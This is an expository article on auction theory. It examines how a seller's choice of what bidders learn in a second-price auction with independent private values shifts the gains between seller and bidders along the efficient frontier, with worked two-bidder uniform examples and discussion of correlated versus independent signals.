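# Efficient allocations under independent private values: the range between seller-optimal and full-information outcomes

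## What is being divided, and what makes an outcome efficient?

In auction theory, an outcome is efficient when the object goes to the bidder who values it most, whether she pays almost nothing or nearly all that it is worth to her. Her payment determines how the seller and the bidders share the gains from the sale, and it depends heavily on what the bidders know when they bid. A seller who controls their information can therefore change how the gains are shared, sometimes without changing who gets the object.

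### One object, private values and the second-price rule

One seller offers one indivisible object to N bidders. Bidder i's value, vᵢ, is the amount of money that owning the object would be worth to her. Values are private, meaning that what the object is worth to one bidder does not depend on what it is worth to anyone else. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where willingness to pay is purely a matter of taste. Values are also independent. Each is drawn separately from the same probability distribution F, so knowing one bidder's value would not help anyone guess another's. Bidders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average gains.

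The economist William Vickrey analysed this independent-private-values model in 1961. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) describes the setting as useful for analysis but rare in practice, and inappropriate for any object whose resale value matters.

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A random draw settles ties. If the bids are 70, 55 and 40, the first bidder wins and pays 55. Her bid affects whether she wins, but only her rivals' bids set the price she pays. Sellers of collectibles have used the format for centuries, and search engines use it to sell advertising space.

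### What the bidders know

In Vickrey's model, bidders know their own values. Suppose instead that they start out knowing only F, and that the seller decides how much more each of them learns. *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions* (Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues, 2022) is motivated by digital advertising, where the owner of a website knows a lot about the person viewing the page, and the advertisers bidding to reach that person depend on what the owner tells them.

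The seller chooses an information structure, a rule that turns the bidders' values into a private signal for each bidder. Formally, it is a joint distribution of values and signals in which the values still follow F, because the seller cannot change them. The seller also cannot fool the bidders on average. Each bidder knows the information structure and uses Bayes' rule to work out her expected value from her signal, so the average of those expected values over all possible signals must equal the mean of F.

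The seller announces the rule in advance and sticks to it. Without this commitment, a seller would be tempted to send everyone an encouraging signal, and bidders who foresaw this would ignore the signals. Bergemann and Morris, in *Information Design*, defend commitment as a useful benchmark but concede that it may be problematic in many settings. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that, under general conditions, a sender who gathers evidence privately and then chooses what to disclose verifiably can do as well as a sender with full commitment. But that model has a single receiver and no auction, so the result does not automatically carry over.

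The assumption that the seller alone controls the information looks more fragile, and Bergemann and colleagues call it substantive. Tian (2026), in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions Revisited*, lets bidders pay to verify their values. The paper finds that the disclosure policy Bergemann and colleagues had shown to maximise revenue no longer does so in general, even when values are uniform, because changing disclosure also changes how much bidders check. The model here rules out such checking.

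A bidder's strategy is a plan that assigns a bid to every signal she might receive. The strategies form a Bayes Nash equilibrium if no bidder can raise her expected gain by switching to another plan while the others keep theirs. "Bayes" refers to how she calculates that expected gain. She knows the information structure and the others' plans, but not their signals, so she weighs the possibilities by their probabilities. She gets the object only when the others bid less than she does, so she also has to consider what their lower bids may reveal about her own value.

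This model comes from *Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which also allows correlated values. The paper adds the restriction that no bidder bids an amount that is certain to exceed her value. To see why this is needed, suppose two bidders know their values, which lie between 0 and 1, and bidder 1 always bids 1 while bidder 2 always bids 0. Neither can gain by changing her plan, because bidder 1 gets the object for free and bidder 2 could win only at a price of 1. Yet bidder 1 wins even when bidder 2 values the object more. The restriction excludes this outcome because a bidder who knows that her value is 0.3 may not bid 1.

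The restriction is mild, though. Bidders who have learned nothing still regard a value of 1 as possible, so the same lopsided bids remain allowed among them. An "outcome" therefore means an information structure together with one particular equilibrium. Liu and colleagues show that an efficient outcome is achievable, meaning that such an equilibrium exists, but other equilibria of the same auction may look quite different.

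### Why every efficient outcome lies on one line

The seller's revenue R is the expected price, which is the expected second-highest bid. Total bidder surplus B is the expected value of the object to the winner minus the expected price, since losers pay nothing and get nothing.

Suppose that the values are 0.8 and 0.5 and that the first bidder wins at price p. She gains 0.8 − p and the seller gains p. The total is 0.8 for any p. The price cancels in the same way for every combination of values, so on average

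B + R = expected value of the object to whoever wins it.

The right-hand side can never exceed maximal welfare, W = E[max(v₁, …, v_N)], and it equals W exactly when a bidder with the highest value wins with probability one. An outcome is therefore efficient exactly when B + R = W. Neither side's share can be negative, because bids are at least zero and a bidder can always avoid a loss by bidding zero. On a graph with axes B and R, the efficient outcomes therefore lie on the straight segment from (0, W) to (W, 0), called the efficient frontier. A change in the bidders' information that keeps the outcome on this frontier only moves money between the bidders and the seller. This does not show that the seller can reach every point on the frontier, since each point needs signals and an equilibrium that produce it.

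The running example has two bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1]. Both values fall below x with probability x², so the higher value has density 2x and mean ∫₀¹ 2x² dx = 2/3. Since the two values sum to 1 on average, the lower one has mean 1/3. Liu and colleagues use the same example and the same figure of 2/3. Their general proofs assume finitely many possible values, but they note that the results extend to continuous ones.

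So W = 2/3, and the frontier is the line B + R = 2/3. For comparison, suppose the seller reveals nothing and both bidders bid their expected value of 1/2. A coin toss then picks the winner, the seller collects 1/2, and the bidders gain nothing on average. The total is 1/2, which is 1/6 less than W (own calculation), because nobody can tell which bidder values the object more.

### Independent signals and own-value signals

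Signals are independent when their joint distribution is the product of their separate distributions. A bidder then learns nothing about the others' signals from her own. He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz (2021) named such signals "private private information", in the paper of that title, because each signal is private and no one else's signal reveals anything about it.

Each signal can still depend on the other bidder's value as well as its recipient's own. In the running case, suppose the seller draws two random numbers, uniform on [0,1] and unrelated to the values, and gives the larger number to the bidder with the higher value. If the values are 0.8 and 0.5 and the numbers are 0.3 and 0.6, bidder 1 receives 0.6 and bidder 2 receives 0.3. Each signal depends on both values because the seller has to compare them before handing out the numbers.

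The signals are nevertheless independent (own calculation). Each bidder is equally likely to have the higher value, whatever the two numbers are. The procedure therefore assigns two independent uniform numbers to the bidders in random order, which leaves them independent and uniform. If bidder 1's signal is 0.6, for example, bidder 1 still considers every number between 0 and 1 equally likely for bidder 2.

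She has learned something about both values, however. Her number is the larger one with probability 0.6, so she has the higher value with the same probability. She therefore expects her own value to be 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.53, and her rival's to be about 0.47. In general, a bidder with signal s expects her value to be (1 + s)/3. This is consistent with independence, which requires only that she learn nothing about her rival's signal.

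The example adapts one from He and colleagues, in which two independent uniform signals concern a yes-or-no fact that is true exactly when they sum to more than 1. They warn against confusing such signals with conditionally independent ones, which are unrelated only once the underlying facts are fixed. Two noisy readings of the same fact are conditionally independent, but anyone who sees a high reading should expect the other to be high too. The numbers in the auction example are instead unrelated until someone learns who has the higher value, which reveals which number is larger.

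Own-value signals form a narrower class, in which each bidder's signal depends only on her own value and on noise that no other signal shares. Bergemann and colleagues study the symmetric form of this class. Since the values are independent, the signals are also independent. A rival's signal is then unrelated to the object's value to a bidder, so she learns nothing about that value from winning and can do no better than bid her expected value.

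Suppose the seller tells each bidder only whether her value is above 1/2. Each bidder then bids her expected value, 3/4 or 1/4. With probability 1/2 the bidders are in different halves, and the one with the higher value wins with an expected surplus of 1/2. Otherwise they tie, the winner pays her expected value, and the bidder with the lower value wins the coin toss half the time. Bidder surplus is 1/4 and revenue is 3/8, for a total of 5/8, slightly below W (own calculation). When the numbers are dealt by rank, the two signals together always identify the bidder with the higher value, although neither bidder knows her value exactly.

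### Why bidders can simply bid their signals

The rank signals produce an efficient outcome only if the bidder with the larger number wins. Suppose that both bidders bid their expected values, (1 + s)/3, so that all bids lie between 1/3 and 2/3. If bidder 1 has the larger number, her value averages 2/3 and the price is at most 2/3. If she has the smaller number, her value averages 1/3 and winning would cost her at least 1/3. She therefore wants to win exactly when her number is larger. Bidding (1 + s)/3 achieves this, so these bids form an equilibrium. The smaller number averages 1/3, so revenue averages (1 + 1/3)/3 = 4/9 and bidder surplus averages 2/9 (own calculation).

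The seller could instead send each bidder (1 + s)/3 in place of s, and she would bid the number she receives. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any information structure and any equilibrium, the seller can replace each signal with the bid it leads to. If a bidder would have randomised, the seller randomises for her, independently of the others. The joint distribution of values and bids stays the same, so R and B do not change.

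A bidder cannot gain by departing from the number she receives, say by bidding 0.5 whenever it is 0.4. If she could, she could also have gained in the original auction by changing her intended bid in the same way, which is impossible because the original plans were an equilibrium. The signals also remain independent, because each new signal depends only on the bidder's old signal and on separate randomness.

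We can therefore scale signals, without loss, so that each bidder bids the number she receives. Liu and colleagues call this truthful bidding, although the bidder is repeating her signal and may have little idea of her value. The scaling also specifies which equilibrium we mean. With the rank signals, any other bidding rule that rises with s and stays between 1/3 and 2/3 would pass the same test, and it would generally lead to a different price. Once the signals are the bids, revenue is the expected second-highest signal.

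In the running example, full information gives each side 1/3, while Liu and colleagues construct independent signals that give the seller the whole 2/3. Which divisions of W can a seller reach with independent signals while the object still goes to the bidder who values it most? Do any of them leave the bidders better off than full information does? How much is the choice of information worth to each side?

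## Why is it an efficient equilibrium for every bidder to learn her own value?

The most direct way to reach the efficient frontier is to tell each bidder what the object is worth to her. She then has good reason to bid that amount, so the object goes to the bidder with the highest value. This reasoning comes from Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. Vickrey was looking for a sealed-bid version of the ordinary open auction, in which bidding rises until one bidder is left and the price stops near the second-highest value.

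### Bidding too much and bidding too little

Suppose a bidder knows that her value is 0.6, and let y be her rivals' highest bid. If she bids 0.6, she wins whenever y is lower and gains 0.6 − y. Otherwise she pays nothing and gets nothing.

If she bids 0.8 instead, the result changes only when y lies between 0.6 and 0.8. She then wins the object but pays y, which is more than it is worth to her. If she bids 0.4, the result changes only when y lies between 0.4 and 0.6. She then loses an object that she could have bought for less than its value. The lower bid never gets her a better price, because the price is y.

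Her gain from each bid is as follows:

| Her bid | y = 0.3 | y = 0.5 | y = 0.7 | y = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Ties do not upset the argument. If y is exactly 0.6, she gains nothing whether she wins or loses.

Bidding 0.6 is therefore weakly dominant. It never does worse than another bid, whatever the rivals do, and for every other bid there is some y against which it does strictly better. When all bidders know their values and bid them, nobody can gain by switching, so the bids form an equilibrium. The bids rank the bidders by value, so the equilibrium is efficient.

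The argument depends on charging the winner exactly the bid she had to beat. Vickrey asked whether charging the third-highest bid might work better, and found that it would not. If our bidder's two rivals bid 0.7 and 0.3, she would want to win under that rule, because she would pay only 0.3. This gives her a reason to bid above her value, and how far above depends on what she expects the others to bid.

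Vickrey assumed that bidders do not collude and that the second-highest bid is genuine. A dishonest seller could submit a false bid just below the top one, which is especially easy if she knows the bidders' values. With values of 0.8 and 0.5, a false bid of 0.79 would raise the price by 0.29. Vickrey suggested having a trustworthy third party receive and certify the bids. In the model, the seller is assumed to follow the auction rules and stick to the information structure.

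Dominance is a stronger property than equilibrium. With the rank signals described earlier, a bidder whose number is 0.6 expects her value to be about 0.53, and bidding that amount is a best reply if her rival bids by the same rule. Now suppose the rival reverses the rule and bids (2 − s)/3, so that low numbers lead to high bids. If the first bidder bids 2/3, she always wins, pays 1/2 on average and gains about 0.033. If she bids 0.53, she wins only when the rival's number is above 0.4, and her average gain falls to about 0.007 (own calculation). Her best bid depends on the rival's strategy because the rival's bid gives information about her value, which it could not do if she already knew her value.

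### Her own value, not everyone's

"Full information" here means that each bidder knows her own value. She does not know the others' values and does not need to. Vickrey considered this one of the main advantages of the second-price rule, because it spares bidders the work of assessing their competitors.

Bidding one's value remains weakly dominant even if the seller publishes everyone's values, because under private values a rival's value doesn't change what the object is worth to anyone else. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, distinguishes two reasons why people may value a painting differently. They may differ in how much they enjoy looking at it, which is the case of private values, or they may have different information about whether it is an old master or a copy. A rival's low valuation is bad news about the painting only in the second case.

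However, publishing the values would make the signals dependent. Every bidder would receive the same list, so each would know what the others had received.

If each bidder learns only her own value, her signal is her value, and the signals have the same joint distribution as the values. The signals are therefore independent if and only if the values are. As Liu and colleagues note, this is why full revelation counts as a private private information structure under independent private values.

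When values are not independent, a bidder who learns her own value can also learn something about her rival's, as an example from Myerson shows. Two bidders each value an object at either 10 or 100. Both values are low with probability 1/3, both are high with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/6. Before a bidder learns her value, she believes that her rival's is 100 with probability 1/2. If she learns that her own is 100, that probability rises to 2/3.

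She still bids 100, because the case-by-case argument does not depend on probabilities, and the outcome is still efficient. The highest value averages 70 and the second-highest 40, which leaves the bidders 30. If the two values were independent, with 10 and 100 still equally likely for each bidder, these figures would be 77.5, 32.5 and 45 (own calculation). The bidders get less under correlation because their values differ with probability 1/3 instead of 1/2.

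### How full information divides the gains

Since everyone bids her value, the winner has the highest value and pays the second-highest. Expected revenue is the expected second-highest value, and bidder surplus is the expected gap between the two:

B = E[highest value − second-highest value].

There is a convenient way to calculate this gap. Pick any amount t. It lies inside the gap exactly when one bidder has a value above t and all the others have values below it. With N bidders, this happens with probability N F(t)ᴺ⁻¹(1 − F(t)), where F(t) is the probability that a value is at most t. Adding up these probabilities over all t gives the average length of the gap:

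B = ∫ N F(t)ᴺ⁻¹ (1 − F(t)) dt.

For values uniform on [0,1], F(t) = t, and the integral is N(1/N − 1/(N+1)) = 1/(N+1). The highest value is below t with probability tᴺ, so its density is N tᴺ⁻¹ and its mean is N/(N+1). Subtracting one from the other gives revenue. The full-information outcome is therefore

W = N/(N+1), R = (N−1)/(N+1), B = 1/(N+1).

Vickrey obtained the same three figures. With two bidders, W is 2/3, and the seller and the bidders get 1/3 each, so each bidder expects 1/6 before she learns her value. With three bidders, revenue is 1/2 and bidder surplus is 1/4. With ten, revenue is 9/11 and bidder surplus is 1/11. The seller gets (N−1)/N of W, so with many bidders, competition alone gives the seller most of the gains. The choice of information can change the division most when there are few bidders.

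The even split between two bidders and the seller depends on the uniform distribution. Suppose instead that each of two values is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The values differ half the time, so bidder surplus is 1/2. The price is 1 only when both values are 1, so revenue is 1/4, half of what the bidders get (own calculation).

The gains also go mostly to bidders with high values. In the running example, a bidder with value v wins with probability v. When she wins, her rival's value averages v/2, so she gains v/2 on average, and her expected gain is v²/2. This is 0.32 for a bidder with value 0.8 and 0.02 for one with value 0.2. This expected gain is called an information rent. Bergemann and colleagues describe full-information revenue as the value of the efficient allocation minus these rents.

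### Why a first-price auction gives the same average split

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. A bidder who bid her value would gain nothing even if she won, so bidders bid less than their values. Vickrey found that with N bidders and uniformly distributed values, each bids (N−1)/N of her value, or half of it when there are two bidders.

Suppose the rival bids half her value. A bid of b (up to 1/2) then wins whenever the rival's value is below 2b, which has probability 2b. A bidder with value v expects to gain 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. The bidder with the higher value therefore wins and pays half her value. Since the higher value averages 2/3, revenue averages 1/3, as in the second-price auction.

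Myerson's revenue-equivalence theorem explains the coincidence. Let Q(v) be the probability that a bidder with value v wins, and U(v) her expected gain. She could always copy the bid of someone with a different value s. She would then win with probability Q(s) and make the same expected payment as that person, but the object would be worth v − s more to her. Copying would give her U(s) + (v − s)Q(s), and in equilibrium this cannot exceed U(v). A bidder with value s must likewise have no reason to copy one with value v. For s below v, the two conditions together give

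(v − s)Q(s) ≤ U(v) − U(s) ≤ (v − s)Q(v).

As s approaches v, this pins down the slope of U, which must equal Q(v). If values start at 0, it follows that

U(v) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵛ Q(x) dx.

The formula does not include payments, so two auctions that give a bidder the same chance of winning at every value, and the same gain at the lowest value, also give her the same expected gain. In the running example, both auctions give the object to the bidder with the higher value, so Q(x) = x, and both leave a bidder with value 0 nothing. Hence U(v) = v²/2 in both. This averages 1/6 per bidder, or 1/3 for the two bidders together, and the seller gets the rest of W.

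The derivation uses independence when it assumes that a copied bid wins with probability Q(s) whatever the copier's own value. If values were positively correlated, a bidder with a high value would expect stronger rivals, and the same bid would win less often for her. The theorem also requires that bidders be risk-neutral and that the auctions being compared use the same rule for who gets the object. A reserve price changes that rule because it sometimes leaves the object unsold. Bergemann and colleagues point out that the equivalence also covers the all-pay auction, in which losers pay their bids too.

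The second-price and first-price auctions yield the same price only on average. If the values are 0.8 and 0.5, the winner pays 0.5 in the second-price auction and 0.4 in the first-price auction. If the values are 0.8 and 0.2, the winner pays 0.2 and 0.4, respectively. Vickrey calculated that with N bidders, the variance of the price is 2N/(N−1) times as large under the second-price rule, or four times as large with two bidders. A seller who disliked risk would therefore prefer the first-price auction.

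The equivalence also fails if bidders draw their values from different distributions. Vickrey studied a case where one bidder's value is uniform on [0,1] and everyone knows the other bidder's value, a. The first-price rule then sometimes gives the object to the bidder with the lower value, while the second-price rule never does. Even so, the first-price rule raises more revenue when a is above about 0.43, and less when a is below it.

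Finally, bidders in the first-price auction must know nothing about their rivals beyond F. In *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris study two bidders with uniform values who know their own values and may also receive information about each other. A range of divisions of the surplus is then possible, including some inefficient ones. The seller can never get the full surplus of 2/3, because a bidder who knows her own value can always secure some gain. In the second-price auction, extra information about rivals gives a bidder no reason to stop bidding her value.

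By revenue equivalence, if bidders know only their own values, the object goes to the bidder with the highest value, and a bidder with the lowest possible value gains nothing, then changing the payment rule cannot change how the surplus is divided on average between the seller and the bidders. Under the last two conditions, the seller can move along the efficient frontier only by changing what the bidders know.

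### Other equilibria of the same auction

Bidding one's value is a best reply to anything the rivals might do, but it need not be the only best reply to what they actually do. This allows other equilibria, some of them very inefficient.

The equilibrium described earlier, in which one bidder always bids 1 and her rival always bids 0, also extends to more than two bidders. Suppose there are three, with values uniform on [0,1], and bidder 1 always bids 1.

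On average the object is worth 1/2 to bidder 1, so total welfare is 1/2 instead of 3/4. The seller gets nothing, so total bidder surplus is also 1/2. This is twice what it is when everyone bids her value (own calculation), although all of it goes to one person. Bidders as a group can thus do better than under full information if the allocation is allowed to be inefficient. It is harder to determine whether they can do so when the allocation must be efficient.

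*All equilibria of the Vickrey auction* (Blume and Heidhues, 2004) characterises every equilibrium for independent private values and three or more bidders. *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction* (Blume, Heidhues and colleagues, 2006) extends the result to several identical objects. With one object, the equilibria include the extreme case above and a milder family, each defined by a threshold. Bidders bid their values when these are above the threshold. When their values are below it, one designated bidder bids the threshold and the others bid zero.

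The milder strategies also form an equilibrium with two bidders. In the running example, let the threshold be 1/2 and let bidder 1 be the designated bidder. There are four equally likely cases:

- If both values are below 1/2, bidder 1 wins for free, and the object is worth 1/4 to her on average.
- If only bidder 1's value is above 1/2, she again wins for free, and the object is worth 3/4 to her on average.
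- If only bidder 2's value is above 1/2, she wins and pays 1/2 for an object worth 3/4 to her on average.
- If both are above 1/2, the higher value wins. It averages 5/6, and the price averages 2/3.

Averaging over the cases gives revenue of 7/24, or about 0.29, and total welfare of 31/48, which is only 1/48 below W. The bidders' combined surplus is 17/48, slightly more than the 1/3 they get when both bid their values (own calculation), but bidder 2's expected gain falls from 1/6 to 1/12.

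Blume and colleagues show that even if all the values became public after the bidding, no bidder would wish that she had bid differently, so such equilibria are hard to dismiss as products of uncertainty. They call the equilibria collusive because the object sometimes sells for nothing, but the bidders need no agreement as long as each expects the others to follow their equilibrium strategies. The equilibria do depend on the designated high bidder taking part, because the others would no longer want to bid zero if she stayed away.

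The model does not allow a bidder who knows her value to bid above it. This rules out both the lopsided equilibria and the threshold equilibria, in which the designated bidder bids 1/2 even when her value is 0.1. Blume and Heidhues show that any effective reserve price would also leave only one equilibrium.

The restriction still allows a bidder to bid less than her value, which is also weakly dominated. The two-bidder example shows why such underbidding does not survive in equilibrium. Suppose bidder 1 bids 0.4 when her value is 0.6. She loses nothing by this only if bidder 2 never bids from 0.4 up to 0.6. Bidder 2 sometimes has a value in that range and may not overbid, so she must then bid below 0.4. She in turn loses nothing only if bidder 1 also bids below 0.4 whenever bidder 1's value is in the range. Sometimes both values are in the range. Both bids are then below 0.4, and each bidder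 would gain by outbidding the other, so this cannot be an equilibrium (own calculation).

With overbidding excluded, bidding one's value is the only equilibrium in the running example, apart from changes at isolated values that have probability zero. The point (1/3, 1/3) therefore does not depend on choosing a favourable equilibrium.

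## What can correlated signals achieve, and why require independence?

Full information gives each side 1/3 in the running example, but other signals can change this division substantially. To see how much, suppose for now that the seller may send any signals, including ones that reveal to a bidder what signals her rivals received.

A second-price auction without a reserve price always sells the object, so total gains B + R cannot fall below the expected lowest value or exceed W, the expected highest value. Neither B nor R can be negative. Liu and colleagues prove that every pair (B, R) that meets these conditions arises in an equilibrium under some information structure.

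With B on the horizontal axis and R on the vertical one, these pairs fill a trapezoid. Its outer slanted edge is the efficient frontier, and along its inner slanted edge the bidder with the lowest value always wins. In the running example the lowest value averages 1/3, so the corners are as follows:

| (B, R) | Winner | Winner's signal | Loser's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2/3, 0) | higher value | her own value | 0 |
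| (0, 2/3) | higher value | slightly more than the loser's signal | a noisy estimate of the higher value |
| (1/3, 0) | lower value | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1/3) | lower value | 1 | the winner's value |

Both inefficient corners work because a bidder who receives the signal 1 bids 1, and nobody gains by paying 1 for the object. She may bid that much because she cannot rule out that her value is close to 1. In the last row, the loser's bid sets a price equal to the winner's value.

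The first-price auction is less flexible. Liu and colleagues point out that its bidders typically cannot get all of W, because that would require zero revenue. Since the winner pays her own bid, winning bids would have to be zero, and any rival with a positive value would want to beat them.

### Leaving everything to the bidders

The seller can bring revenue down to zero by telling the bidder with the highest value her value and sending everyone else a signal of zero. If the values are 0.8 and 0.5, bidder 1 receives and bids 0.8, bidder 2 receives and bids 0, and bidder 1 gets the object for free.

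Bidder 1 cannot improve on a price of zero. Bidder 2 knows neither value, but she knows that her rival's is at least as high as her own. She could win only by outbidding her rival, and would then pay the rival's value, so she has no reason to bid.

She bids nothing for an object worth 1/3 to her on average because bidding 1/3 would lose her money. She would win only when the higher value was below 1/3, which happens one time in nine. The object would then be worth 1/9 to her on average and cost her 2/9, so her average loss overall would be 1/81 (own calculation).

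Bidder 2's caution depends on bidder 1 bidding her full value, even though bidder 1 could win at the same price of zero with any positive bid. If bidder 1 bid only a third of her value, bidder 2 could always win by bidding 1/3. On average, bidder 2 would pay 2/9 for an object worth 1/3 to her (own calculation). The equilibrium is still reasonable to expect, because bidder 1 knows her value and bidding it is weakly dominant.

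The signals are as far from independent as they could be. Each bidder receives a zero half the time, so independent signals would both be zero a quarter of the time, but these signals are never both zero.

### Leaving everything to the seller

At the opposite corner, the winner must pay on average exactly what the object is worth to her, and she must still be willing to win. Write v̄ for the highest value. Liu and colleagues' construction starts by adding normally distributed noise ζ, with standard deviation τ, to get

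Y = v̄ + ζ.

Let μ(y) be the expected highest value given that Y = y. The bidder with the highest value receives the signal μ(Y + Δ), where Δ is a fixed positive number, and every other bidder receives μ(Y). The function μ rises with y because its slope is the variance of v̄ given Y = y, divided by τ². The bidder with the highest value therefore always has the highest signal, so the outcome is efficient if each bidder bids their own signal.

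The price is μ(Y). All bidders are equally likely to have the highest value, whatever v̄ and the noise turn out to be, so winning gives a bidder no information about v̄ beyond Y. Given Y, the object is therefore worth μ(Y) to the winner on average, which equals the price. Expected revenue is E[μ(Y)] = E[v̄] = W.

A bidder cannot tell from her signal whether she is the winner. Take the running example with τ and Δ both equal to 0.1, and suppose that a bidder receives 0.62. She could be in either of two situations (own calculation):

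| | She has the higher value | She has the lower value |
|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Rival's signal | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Average worth of the object to her | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Result of bidding 0.62 | wins, pays 0.52 | loses |

A bid above 0.71 would also win in the right-hand case, at a loss of about 0.40. A bid below 0.52 would never win, so she would gain nothing. Any bid between 0.52 and 0.71 gives the same result as 0.62, so 0.62 is a best bid but not the only one.

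The winner breaks even only on average. If Y is 0.6 because the higher value is 0.55 and the noise is 0.05, she pays 0.62 for an object she values at 0.55.

The noise prevents a problem at the top of the range. If the seller instead told the loser v̄ exactly and sent the winner v̄ + 0.1, a winner with a value of 0.95 would receive 1.05. She would know that this exceeded her value, and the model does not allow her to bid it. With the noise, every signal lies strictly between 0 and 1, and no bidder can be sure that her value is below her signal (own calculation).

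Here too, each bidder's signal reveals a lot about her rival's. A bidder who receives 0.62 knows that her rival received either 0.52 or 0.71.

### Everything in between, by tossing a coin

A seller who can reach the corners of the trapezoid can reach the rest of it by randomizing among them. Suppose the seller tosses a coin that lands heads with probability p and tells every bidder the result. After heads, the seller uses the signals that leave all the surplus to the bidders, and after tails, the signals that leave them none. The bidders know which case they are in, so the equilibrium for that case still holds. On average B = pW and R = (1 − p)W, so the seller can reach every point on the efficient frontier by varying p. Randomizing among all four corners reaches the inefficient points as well.

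With a fair coin, the running example yields (1/3, 1/3), the same outcome as under full information, but the prices in individual sales are very different. The object is free half the time, and its price averages 2/3 otherwise.

### Why economists linked extraction to correlation

The idea that correlation deprives bidders of their gains predates the study of signal design and comes from auctions with an extra charge. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, study bidders who have information about each other that the seller lacks. They characterise when a suitable auction earns the seller as much as she would earn if she knew every bidder's willingness to pay. The seller makes each bidder accept a lottery whose outcome depends on the others' information.

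Myerson's example from the previous section illustrates this. Two bidders each value an object at 10 or 100, and their values agree with probability 2/3. In a second-price auction, a bidder with value 100 expects to gain 30, since one time in three she pays only 10, and a bidder with value 10 expects to gain nothing. The seller can add a side bet in which each bidder pays 60 if her rival bids 100 and receives 30 if her rival bids 10. The average cost of this bet is 2/3 × 60 − 1/3 × 30 = 30 for a bidder with value 100 and 1/3 × 60 − 2/3 × 30 = 0 for a bidder with value 10. Each bidder still bids her value, because her own bid does not affect her bet. Whatever her value, she now expects to gain nothing, so she is just willing to take part and the seller collects the entire surplus (own calculation).

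The bet works because the two types of bidder disagree about the odds. If the values were independent, both types would expect the same payment, and the seller could not charge one of them 45 and the other nothing. A slight disagreement is enough if the stakes are high. If the values matched with probability 0.51, the bidder would pay about 1,125 when her rival bid 100 and receive about 1,080 otherwise (own calculation). The lecture notes *Auctions 4* make the general point that the payments can grow without limit as the distribution approaches independence.

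McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, extend the argument to a large class of mechanisms and call the rents from private information an artifact of assuming independence. Liu and colleagues quote the paper's conclusion that arbitrarily small amounts of correlation are "enough to render private information valueless".

That is too strong in general. The slides *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* (McAfee and Reny, 2025) give the exact condition, which is that no type's beliefs about the rival may be a weighted average of other types' beliefs. They include a correlated example that fails this condition, in which a bidder of type t assigns density 1 + (2s − 1)t to her rival's type s. The beliefs of type 1/2 are then halfway between those of types 0 and 1. If types are values, type 1/2 expects to gain 1/12 from a second-price auction, type 0 expects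 0, and type 1 expects 1/3. Charging types 0 and 1 their full gains would mean charging type 1/2 at least 1/6, which is more than her gain, so she would stay away (own calculation).

There are other reasons to doubt full extraction. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, show that the result that extraction is possible for almost all priors depends on considering a nonconvex family of priors, one that is not closed under mixing. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites an earlier finding that full extraction fails when bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability. The example illustrates the limited-liability problem, since a bidder with value 10 may lose the auction and still owe 60. The 2003 paper adds that extraction fails if payments can depend only on the bids, as they do in most popular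 auctions.

The seller in our model cannot offer side bets, and in a plain second-price auction the bidders in Myerson's example keep their surplus of 30. Correlation can therefore help this seller only by changing the bids.

Badanidiyuru, Bhawalkar and Xu (2017), in *Targeting and Signaling in Ad Auctions*, found a way to do this. In their example, three bidders have one of two sets of values, where ε is a small number:

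| Probability | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ε | 2ε | ε | 1 |
| ε | 1 | 1 − ε | ε |

The seller tells bidders 2 and 3 which row applies and tells bidder 1 nothing. Bidders 2 and 3 bid their values. Bidder 1 expects the object to be worth less than 3ε to her, yet she bids at least 1 − ε. In the bottom row this bid wins her an object worth 1, and in the top row she pays nothing because bidder 3 bids 1 and wins. The top row almost always applies, and her bid sets the price in that row. With ε = 0.01, revenue is at least 0.99. If the seller had to make the same announcement to everyone, revenue could not exceed 0.03.

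Badanidiyuru and colleagues generalise this to a scheme in which the seller takes almost the whole surplus, provided that every combination of the bidders' possible values can occur and that each bidder's value can be zero. The seller still can't capture any amount by which one bidder's value exceeds the highest value any other bidder could have, but this amount is zero when all values come from the same distribution. The result is stronger than Liu and colleagues' corner construction in that it holds even in the worst equilibrium, as long as bidders who have a dominant strategy use it, but weaker in that it only approaches full extraction.

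Independent signals do not necessarily protect bidders, since Liu and colleagues construct independent signals that allow full extraction. Earlier work had also seemed to support the view that independence protects them. He and colleagues note that independent signals are the worst case for the auctioneer in some problems of robust mechanism design, where the seller does not know what the bidders know. In the first-price auction, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris reached the highest bidder surplus with essentially independent signals, and used correlated ones to minimise it. Liu and colleagues observe that neither result proves that independence protects bidders.

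### What independence keeps private

Independence also matters in practice. Liu and colleagues give the example of an advertising platform that sends each bidder a score based on sensitive user data. If a bidder can work out from her score what her rivals were shown, information leaks between bidders. Both efficient corner constructions have this problem.

A similar concern led He and colleagues to independent signals. In their example, a recommender knows a job applicant's age and whether the applicant is qualified. The recommender wants to tell an employer as much as possible about the qualification without revealing anything about the age. If the two are correlated, reporting the qualification reveals something about the age. He and colleagues treat the age and the recommendation as two signals about the qualification and require them to be independent. In an auction, the rival's signal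 corresponds to the applicant's age.

Requiring independence limits how much the signals can convey together. Two people cannot both learn the same uncertain fact perfectly from independent signals, because each would then know what the other had been told. Kevin He and colleagues compare the problem to dividing a pie whose pieces add up to less than the whole. The limit still allows full information, where each bidder learns their own value exactly, because the bidders' values are independent.

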